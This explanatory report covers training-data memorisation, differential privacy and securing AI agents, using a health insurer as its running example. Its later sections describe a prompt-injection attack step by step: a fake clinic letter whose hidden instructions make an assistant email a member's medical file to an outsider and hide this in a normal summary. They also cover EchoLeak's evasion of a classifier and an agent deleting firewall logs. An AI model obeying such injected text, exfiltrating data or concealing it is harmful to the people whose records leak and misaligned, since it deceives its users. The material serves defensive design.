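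Researchers measure memorisation mainly through extraction, getting the model to reproduce its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 word for word.

A model can reproduce text from its training data without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages that weren't in it. The model produced the correct next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably guesses. A company that tests its own model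 for memorisation needs a similar comparison group.

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training set. The attacker usually checks how well the model predicts the record, since models tend to predict their training text better than similar new text. Knowing that a record was included can be harmful by itself. If an insurer trained a model only on cancer patients' claims, confirming that someone's claim was in the training set would reveal that they had cancer.

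### What researchers have extracted

In the best-known early study, from 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to extract training data from GPT-2, an OpenAI model. They had the model generate 600,000 samples of text. As *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains, they then used membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from the training data. They checked 1,800 samples and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Some of these included real people's names and contact details. Later work by Carlini's group found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data and the length of the prompt.

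Commercial models have safeguards against this, but they are unreliable. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced these models, and a famous novel probably appears in training data many times, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a medical record that appears once.

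Membership inference is also fairly weak against a model's initial training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

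Fine-tuning is riskier, probably because the training set is much smaller and training passes over it several times. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text just before each address or number and tried to get the model to produce what followed.

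The results depended heavily on repetition and on the model. The researchers extracted 16.4% of the details that appeared 5 times in Llama 3.2 1B's training data, 64.4% of those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. They extracted almost nothing from Gemma 3 1B at 10 repetitions but 61.7% at 50. To check whether some details were simply easier to learn, they also trained a third model on the same 50 details at different frequencies. Extraction rose from zero when details appeared once to 98% when they appeared 50 times.

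Noor and colleagues also found that membership inference doesn't reliably show whose details can be extracted from a model. One attack scored above 0.96 at recognising training records in several fine-tuned models, but only 0.544 at predicting which details the researchers could extract. A company therefore has to test extraction directly.

A model can memorise personal data even if its task never requires it to produce any. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning made models more confident in predicting personal data even when that data appeared only in the inputs. If the insurer trained a model only to sort claim letters into categories, the model might still retain phone numbers from the letters.

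### How developers misuse the data they hold

On 17 November 2026 Belgium's data protection authority announced an order against an app that lets people create their own chatbots. Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* explains that the company could lawfully train on ordinary conversations, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards. But the company also trained on conversations that revealed sensitive matters such as health, sexual orientation or religion, without the explicit consent this required.

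The company received a reprimand and must comply within four months or owe up to €2,000 a day. It can still appeal. The order will be hard to follow because people mention their health in passing, so the company must either recognise these remarks reliably or get explicit consent from everyone whose chats it uses.

AI agents raise the same problem for people who never used the product. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read, but had since committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote the messages probably don't know that an agent is reading them.

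A company can also pass data to outside developers. The FTC alleged in a complaint that the dating app OkCupid gave another company nearly three million user photos, along with location data, without any contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the recipient. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, a facial recognition company, and dates its request for the data to 2014. In 2026, after the photos had been out of users' control for more than a decade, OkCupid and its parent company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed not to make similar misrepresentations.

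Staff can also read users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe the work of contractors who read them to rate ChatGPT's replies. The practice is older than chatbots. According to Fortune, Apple contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive recordings from the voice assistant Siri, and Amazon had thousands of people transcribing clips from Alexa. Developers need some human review to judge the quality of answers, but they could limit it to users who have agreed to it.

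Keeping data longer than necessary increases the amount a breach can expose. In June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit how long it keeps the rest, after a breach exposed the data of 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The company was not an AI developer, but AI developers that keep old chat logs face the same risk.

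### What the developers' terms allow

The largest developers offer businesses better terms than consumers. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. Anthropic asked consumers whether to allow training, and kept their data for up to five years if they agreed and generally for 30 days if they did not. If human reviewers had seen a Gemini conversation, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Christakis observes that most users will never read such terms.

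All three companies said that they did not train on paying business customers' data by default, but they could still store it. OpenAI, for example, generally stored API inputs from business customers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and offered some customers the option of having nothing stored.

Developers revise these terms often, so the insurer should check the current version and write the parts it depends on into its contract. It should also make sure that claims staff use the business service, because a personal account on the same chatbot may fall under consumer terms.

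### Seven controls and what they miss

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published *AI Data Security*, a non-binding guide to protecting the data used in AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it particularly to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, the three main risks it addresses are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data.

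These are mostly risks to the accuracy of data. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* reports that the guide's ten steps begin with checking that sources are reliable. But the steps also include access controls, encryption, privacy-preserving techniques and secure deletion. For a company that mainly wants to keep records confidential, it makes sense to apply controls in the order the data moves.

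The first step is to leave out data the model doesn't need, because it cannot memorise data it was never trained on. A model that sorts claims, for example, doesn't need bank details or dates of birth. Those columns are easy to drop from a database, but members also write such details in letters, where software has to find them before they can be removed. Leaving data out of fine-tuning also doesn't remove personal data that the underlying model learned in its original training.

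Removing duplicates makes extraction harder by reducing repetition. It works well on identical documents but would miss a phone number that appears in 20 different letters from the same member. People with chronic illnesses file the most claims, so they would often be the most exposed. The insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many of each member's records go into the training set.

Redaction replaces names, addresses and similar details with blanks or labels, but it does not make collecting personal data lawful. Canadian regulators investigating OpenAI learned that it masks phone numbers, email addresses and private individuals' names before training, PPC Land reports. They still concluded that ChatGPT's initial development had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, according to OIPC Alberta, one of the regulators.

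Redaction also misses some identifiers, and the details it leaves, such as a rare disease and a small town, can together identify someone. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning medical notes. Adding random noise to the notes leaked much less personal information when a language model had redacted them first.

Restricting access limits how many people can read the training set and stored conversations, and logging access helps investigators find out who read them. Neither can stop an authorised person from reading a record out of curiosity, although a log that someone checks may discourage it.

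Encryption protects data on a stolen disk or in transit between companies. But the training software has to decrypt the records to learn from them, so encryption doesn't affect what the model memorises.

A deletion schedule has to cover backups, contractors' copies and the intermediate files engineers make while preparing data. A court can override the schedule. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the requirement lasted until late September. Deleting a training file does not change a model already trained on it.

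The last control is to test the finished model before anyone uses it. Before training, the insurer could add invented members to the data, including some phone numbers once and others 20 times, and hold back a similar set of invented members. If testers can extract the planted numbers more often than the held-back ones, the model has memorised some of its training data. If they find no difference, attacks they didn't try might still extract data.

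### Can a model forget?

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on a member's claims, and she then makes a valid request to have her data erased. The reliable way to remove her data's influence is to retrain the model without her claims. Retraining a large general-purpose model would be extremely expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which uses a little extra training to make a model stop producing particular information.

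A model may retain information that it no longer produces when asked. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models on people's names and email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron. They then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text until the addresses became harder to recover. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on answers it had generated itself, without giving it any real addresses.

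This brought back some of the lost information. The share of addresses recovered rose by between 6 and 21 percentage points. In one comparison, it rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses before, but did not rise in a matching model that had never seen them. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have revived old information rather than just teaching the models to guess what email addresses look like.

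The experiment mostly concerns models that appeared to forget on their own. When Li and colleagues first applied an explicit unlearning method, their attack became much less effective. They also cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning reversed apparent unlearning. Unlearning is useful for reducing risk, but a company that uses it should repeat its extraction tests after any further training. It should also not tell the member that it has erased her data from the model.

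### Differential privacy

Testing can reveal a leak but can't prove that there isn't one. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

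Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most about e^ε times more likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The other number, δ (delta), allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

To see what ε means in practice, set δ to zero and suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a member's record was in the training set. The odds are then 1 to 1. Studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty cannot exceed

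e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Differential privacy guarantees that an attacker remains in considerable doubt at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 it allows the attacker to be nearly certain. A supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore tells its customers very little about how well the data is protected.

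Developers usually achieve differential privacy by modifying the training process. For each training example, the software calculates an adjustment to the model's weights and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. The software then adds up the adjustments and includes random noise before updating the model. The size limit prevents any single example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect it does have.

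Shrinking the adjustments alone is not enough. When Noor and colleagues did so without adding noise, extraction from Llama 3.2 1B fell to almost nothing at 10 repetitions but reached 100% at 50. With noise at ε = 5, they extracted none of the details from any of the four models in 9,600 attempts. They also extracted none in tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

The table shows little protection at ε = 5 or 8 because it gives an upper limit on how well any conceivable attack could do, whereas Noor and colleagues tried particular attacks on small models. A company that chooses ε = 8 may well be safe in practice, but it is relying more on experiments than on the mathematical guarantee.

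The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a small model whose initial training used differential privacy throughout, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) notes that repeated sequences count as separate records, and that some documents could appear up to seven times. For the insurer, a guarantee of ε = 1 per claim becomes ε = 8 for a member with eight claims, which raises the ceiling from 73.1% to 99.97%. The insurer should therefore ask for a guarantee that covers all of a member's records together.

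The insurer should also choose a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A system that published each record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001, but with a million records it would expose about ten.

### What differential privacy costs

Noise that hides individual records also makes a model less accurate. The table shows results on tests of general ability, as percentages.

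| Model and test | ε | Without differential privacy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B compared with Gemma 3 1B, trivia questions | 2 | 39.8 | 11.2 |
| The same models, easy science questions | 2 | 71.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, the same task | 5 | 86.5 | 73.8 |

The first two rows probably overstate the loss in usefulness, because Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. VaultGemma's developers estimate that it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The smaller loss for Gemma 2 suggests that the loss varies a lot between models, so a company has to measure it on its own model.

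Training with differential privacy can make a language model get more facts wrong, which is a particular concern with medical claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and checked what it then wrote about the same topics. For articles about AI, the share of correct statements fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The private models tended to make up facts they had failed to learn rather than leave them out.

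Other results are more encouraging. After private fine-tuning, the medical chatbot in *PrivMedChat* (2026) matched reference answers about as closely as an ordinary version did. But an answer can resemble the reference and still give the wrong dose. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often predicted text better than ordinary ones while getting more facts wrong. According to *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a strong small model lost accuracy on medical questions mostly because of the fine-tuning itself, and differential privacy added to the loss. Better methods help a little. Sha and colleagues raised one small model's average accuracy at ε = 5 from 65.0% to 67.3% by updating only selected layers.

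### If the insurer fine-tunes a model on claims

The insurer might want a model that knows its claim codes and writes summaries in its house style. It has several options:

| Choice | What could still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No training; the assistant fetches records when it needs them | The files it fetches | The model may handle unusual claims less well |
| Fine-tune on claims that staff invent | Very little, if staff don't copy real cases | Staff time, and less realistic examples |
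| Fine-tune on redacted claims | Identifiers the software missed and rare combinations of details | Redaction and leakage testing |
| Fine-tune on redacted claims with differential privacy | Less, depending on ε | Lower accuracy and specialist engineers |
| Fine-tune on raw claims | Any detail that appears often | Low at first, but high after a leak |

Fetching records is the best starting point because the permission check still applies, but the insurer must then control what the assistant does with them. Invented claims are usually enough to teach a model a format or a writing style. Training on raw claims would be hard to defend as "appropriate" security under the GDPR when safer methods are available.

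If the insurer needs to train its model on real claims, for example to recognise unusual billing patterns, it should first establish that the law allows it to use health data this way. It should then redact the claims, limit the number from each member and use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) used computer code to compare LoRA with training that changes all of a model's weights. When the two models predicted text equally well, a membership attack scored 0.6 against the LoRA model and 0.83 against the other.

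Differential privacy is worth adding if people outside the claims department will use the model and the model remains accurate enough with it. The insurer would probably have to train an open-weight model itself, because a hosted fine-tuning service may not offer differential privacy. It also has to count the privacy loss from every round of training. By simple addition, retraining on the same records every quarter at ε = 1 gives a total of ε = 4 after a year, which raises the maximum certainty an attacker could reach from 73.1% to 98.2%.

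LoRA also makes it easier to respond when a member asks the insurer to erase her data. The insurer can delete the additional weights, remove her claims from the training set and train new weights, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. It needs a record of which claims were used to train each version, and it has to delete every copy of the old weights.

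## Protecting the data and tools a deployed AI system can reach

An assistant that fetches records when it needs them can leak those records even if its model has memorised nothing. One cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the assistant reads. Another is excess access, in which the assistant can open records its user isn't allowed to see, so it can reveal someone else's file without any attack. A company can largely eliminate excess access with ordinary software. It can make prompt injection rarer and limit the damage, but nobody has shown how to rule it out.

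### How a letter becomes a leak

Prompt injection can cause a leak when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The insurer's assistant has all three, because it can open medical records, read incoming letters and send email. An attack could go like this:

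1. A fraudster posing as a clinic sends the insurer a letter about a real member, with instructions for the assistant hidden in it.
2. A claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the member's claim. The software gives the model both the request and the letter.
3. The model treats the hidden instructions as part of its task and requests the member's full file. The handler may open that file, so the software fetches it.
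4. The model requests an email to an outside address with the file attached, and the software sends it.
5. The model writes a normal summary of the claim, and the handler notices nothing.

Removing any of the three conditions prevents the leak, but it is easy to overlook a way for data to get out. Willison describes attacks in which the assistant puts private data into the address of a web link, so that clicking the link sends the data to the attacker's server. Injected text can also do harm without sending anything out, for example by getting the assistant to recommend paying a false claim.

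Security researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could extract data by sending one crafted email, without logging in to anything. The attack evaded a Microsoft classifier meant to detect prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

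### When the assistant can open more than its user

Suppose an insurer connects its assistant to the records system through a single account that can open every file. A member named Garcia asks about "the Garcia claim", and the assistant summarises another Garcia's claim. The model did roughly what the member asked, but it disclosed someone else's data without anyone attacking the system.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, gives the similar example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Excess access can also let users do things they aren't authorized to do. In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives an agent broad access to install software updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean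 up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them.

The insurer's per-user permission check stops one member from seeing another's file, but the software has to repeat it for every request. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions it obtained at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should have required a new check each time.

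Per-user checks can be expensive to add to an old records system that recognises only one account for all outside software, because the insurer would have to build and maintain a layer in between. The checks also wouldn't stop the false clinic's letter, because the claims handler is allowed to open the member's file. Without them, though, even a model that resisted every injection could show one Garcia the other's claim.

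### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the attacker control one piece of the material the model read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final answer.

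Some attacks succeeded against every one of the 13 models. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, like the claims assistant, were more vulnerable on average than coding agents or agents that operate a screen. The attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

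Switching to another supplier's model offers limited protection. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. One type of attack succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording.

Developers have since reported lower rates for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, which are hidden in outside content. Astra's measured failure rate therefore depends on the test and the number of attempts.

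Claude Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 5.5%, respectively.

The two developers reported results on different sets of attacks, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives reasons for caution about a newer Gray Swan test, in which an automated attacker inserts injections into 85 recorded agent sessions and replays each session on the model under test. Replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour. Gray Swan also trained the attacker against Claude models, so its attacks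 may work better on some models than on others.

How an attack reaches a system also affects how often it succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks typed into a chat but 3.77% of indirect ones. If a supplier quotes only the direct-attack rate, the insurer learns little about the risk from hostile letters. The insurer should ask for results on indirect attacks against tool-using agents, including the number of attempts and which safeguards were on.

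Some suppliers may not have published such results. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Where results are missing, the insurer can run its own tests or hire a tester. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, covers longer office tasks and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested.

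### What 200 attempts can add up to

A fraudster can send more than one letter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 200, this gives 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A low success rate per letter can therefore make a leak likely over a year.

Independence means that an attacker learns nothing from one attempt about the next, which is unrealistic. The table compares the formula's predictions with test results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

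| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

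The formula overestimates the risk in every row. A likely reason is that success rates differ widely between scenarios, which an average hides. Imagine 100 companies, each with an assistant, where every attack works on one assistant and no attack works on the other 99. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 1% chance of success, whether they try once or 200 times. If each attempt instead had an independent 1% chance of success against any assistant, 200 attempts on each would produce at least one success against about 87 of them. The insurer can't tell from a published average which of these situations it is in.

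The assumption can also make the risk look too small, because attackers can learn what works. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half succeeded again. Once a fraudster finds wording that works, the next letter's chance of success may be closer to 50% than 1%. The fraudster can also practise on another company's assistant that uses the same model.

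The insurer has some influence over how many attempts an attacker gets, because it can limit how many documents one sender may submit and investigate the first suspicious one. The formula, however, assumes that the defender does nothing between attempts.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. To explain why a claim was denied, a health insurer's AI assistant needs the decision, its date and the relevant policy terms, but not ten years of the member's diagnoses. The insurer could give the assistant a tool that returns only the three items it needs. The insurer could also run separate assistants for members and staff, and not let the members' assistant send email, since members can read the answer in the chat.

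This makes the assistant less flexible. Staff will ask questions that the narrow tool can't answer, and someone has to decide each time whether to widen it. The insurer should also review old permissions regularly, because teams tend to add access for a project and forget to remove it.

Credentials, the keys or tokens that let software log in, should expire quickly. The insurer's systems could issue one that opens a single member's file for ten minutes. A thief who copied it the next day couldn't use it, whereas a permanent key to the whole database would work until someone noticed the theft. Each agent should have its own credentials, so that staff can shut one down without stopping the others. With short-lived credentials, however, the assistant stops working when the service that issues them fails. Expiry also doesn't protect against a prompt injection that succeeds within the ten minutes.

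### Controlling what gets out

Limiting outbound channels would stop the false clinic's attack at the fourth step. The model could write the text of an email while ordinary software filled in the address that the insurer has on file for the member, so the model could not choose another recipient. The software should also remove links to unfamiliar websites from the assistant's answers. The assistant should not be able to change a member's address, because an attacker could have it do that before sending the email.

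Such limits block some legitimate work. A member who has just changed doctors may want the insurer to send records to a clinic it has never dealt with. A claims handler can approve these exceptions. But if every email needed approval and the assistant sent 2,000 a day, checking each for 30 seconds would take staff about 17 hours a day, and many would soon approve emails without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a new recipient or attaching medical records.

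Software outside the model should determine when to ask for approval. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's data leak rate from 14.1% to 8.8%, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A written policy works only if the model recognises that it applies. The joint guidance therefore recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. The approval screen for an email should also show the actual recipient and attachment, because a model that has followed injected instructions may describe the email misleadingly.

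Logging mainly helps a company detect and investigate leaks. A record of the email alone would look legitimate, since the assistant sent it from its usual account. The log should therefore list the user, the file opened and the documents the model had read beforehand, so that an investigator can trace the email to the letter. The guidance advises against giving agents write access to their logs. Detailed logs are expensive to store and review, and they create another collection of medical data the insurer has to protect.

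### Better models or tighter designs?

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions and add filters that look for them. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra against an automated attacker. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Adding a filter therefore does not guarantee protection, and how much it helps depends heavily on its quality.

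These measures are convenient for deployers because they require little work and leave the assistant free to handle unusual requests. However, they make attacks less likely to succeed without setting a firm limit, and attackers can look for whatever still gets through.

The alternative is to design the system so that injected text can't cause certain actions even if it fools the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses both approaches. Microsoft marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it, and runs filters to detect attacks. It has also developed FIDES, which blocks indirect injections with fixed rules based on information flow control.

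In information flow control, software labels each piece of data by how confidential it is and how far to trust its source. Anything the model produces from that data inherits the labels. At the insurer, the clinic's letter would be labeled untrusted and the member's file confidential. A rule could then forbid the software from sending confidential material to an outside address after the model had read untrusted text. This would block the fraudster's email however persuasive the letter was, because the model plays no part in applying the rule.

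Another design uses two models. One reads the letter but has no tools, and may return only a date, an amount and a treatment code in a fixed format. The other can use tools but never receives the letter. Hidden instructions to send an email can't fit into a field that accepts only a date. The fraudster can still lie about the amount, so the insurer needs its usual fraud checks.

Both designs are worse at handling legitimate requests that arrive in documents. A genuine letter asking the insurer to send a file to a new clinic looks much like an attack, so the software has to refuse it or pass it to a person. The protection also depends on engineers labelling every source correctly and covering every channel through which data can leave.

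How much inconvenience is justified depends partly on whether better models will solve prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of real scenarios (at 95% confidence). The result also applies to one kind of agent in Anthropic's own software, whereas the insurer wrote the software around its assistant itself.

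A company that holds medical records should use fixed rules to control the few actions that could cause a serious leak, such as sending files outside the company. Training and filters are a reasonable defence for other actions, where a mistake might produce a poor summary that a claims handler can correct. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough and call for defences in the system's design.

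### What the joint guidance asks of deployers

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together. It advises organisations to treat agents as part of their existing security work. Its main requests of deployers, which it calls "operators", are to:

- give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never broad or unrestricted access;
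- start with little access and autonomy, and expand them only as evaluations justify it;
- limit each agent's privileges and use credentials that expire when the job is done;
- require human approval for actions that are harmful if wrong or hard to reverse;
- allow only approved tools and versions;
- monitor what agents do internally as well as their inputs and outputs;
- prepare to contain a compromised agent and restore an earlier version;
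- decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

The agencies probably intend their request to avoid sensitive tasks as a cautious starting point that organisations can move beyond as their controls improve. Taken literally, the request would rule out the insurer's assistant, because it reads medical records. But the guidance also describes controls for "high stakes" actions, including approval by several agents as well as a person, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such work. The agencies don't explain how an organisation can tell when its controls are good enough to move on to sensitive tasks.

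The insurer could begin with an assistant that explains policy terms and has no access to members' files. It could then add claim decisions for the logged-in member, and later let staff use the assistant to summarise letters, with no email tool. At each stage it would need test results showing that the existing controls worked. It might also find that a form letter or an ordinary search page would be enough. The guidance recommends considering such alternatives before using an agent.

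The guidance is not law, but in the National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), lawyers at the firm Polsinelli predict that it will help shape duties of care and legal obligations. Their prediction is plausible because courts and regulators need a benchmark to apply laws that require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security. An insurer that gave an agent unrestricted access to medical records, against the published advice of six government agencies, would struggle to defend that choice after a leak.

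### When the model, tool and settings come from different firms

Suppose the false clinic's attack succeeds. The AI company, the supplier of the email tool and the insurer can each blame the other two, because the AI company's model followed the hidden instructions, the supplier's tool sent the file, and the insurer had configured the tool to accept any address.

The joint guidance assigns security work to different parties but doesn't allocate liability among them. It directs most of its design advice to developers, its development advice to developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. It advises organisations to define legal accountability in their policies, but a company's policy can't bind its suppliers.

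Under the GDPR, the member can hold the insurer accountable as controller, while the AI company has its own security duty as processor. If both are responsible for the damage, the member can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The email tool's supplier is also a processor if it handles the messages on its own servers. If the supplier only sold software that the insurer runs, the insurer would probably have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

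Between the firms, much depends on who could have prevented the failure and what they promised each other:

| What went wrong | Firm best placed to prevent it | What the insurer should get in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The model followed instructions in a letter | The AI company, though it can't promise complete resistance | Injection test results, and notice before the model changes |
| The email tool accepted any address | The insurer if a restriction was available; otherwise the tool's supplier | A list of permitted recipients that the model can't alter |
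| The assistant could open unrelated members' files | The insurer | Support for passing on each user's identity |
| A thief used a credential stolen from the tool's supplier | The supplier, and the insurer if it issued a permanent credential | Short expiry times and prompt notice of a breach |

The insurer also needs evidence of what happened. The AI company may have the text that the model received, while the tool's supplier has the record of the email and the insurer has the settings. The guidance warns that fragmented logs can make it hard to explain a failure or assign responsibility. The insurer should require each supplier to keep the relevant logs for a fixed period, label each request with a shared reference number and hand over the records after a suspected leak. It should also test this arrangement by sending a harmless planted instruction through the system and asking the three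 firms to reconstruct what happened.

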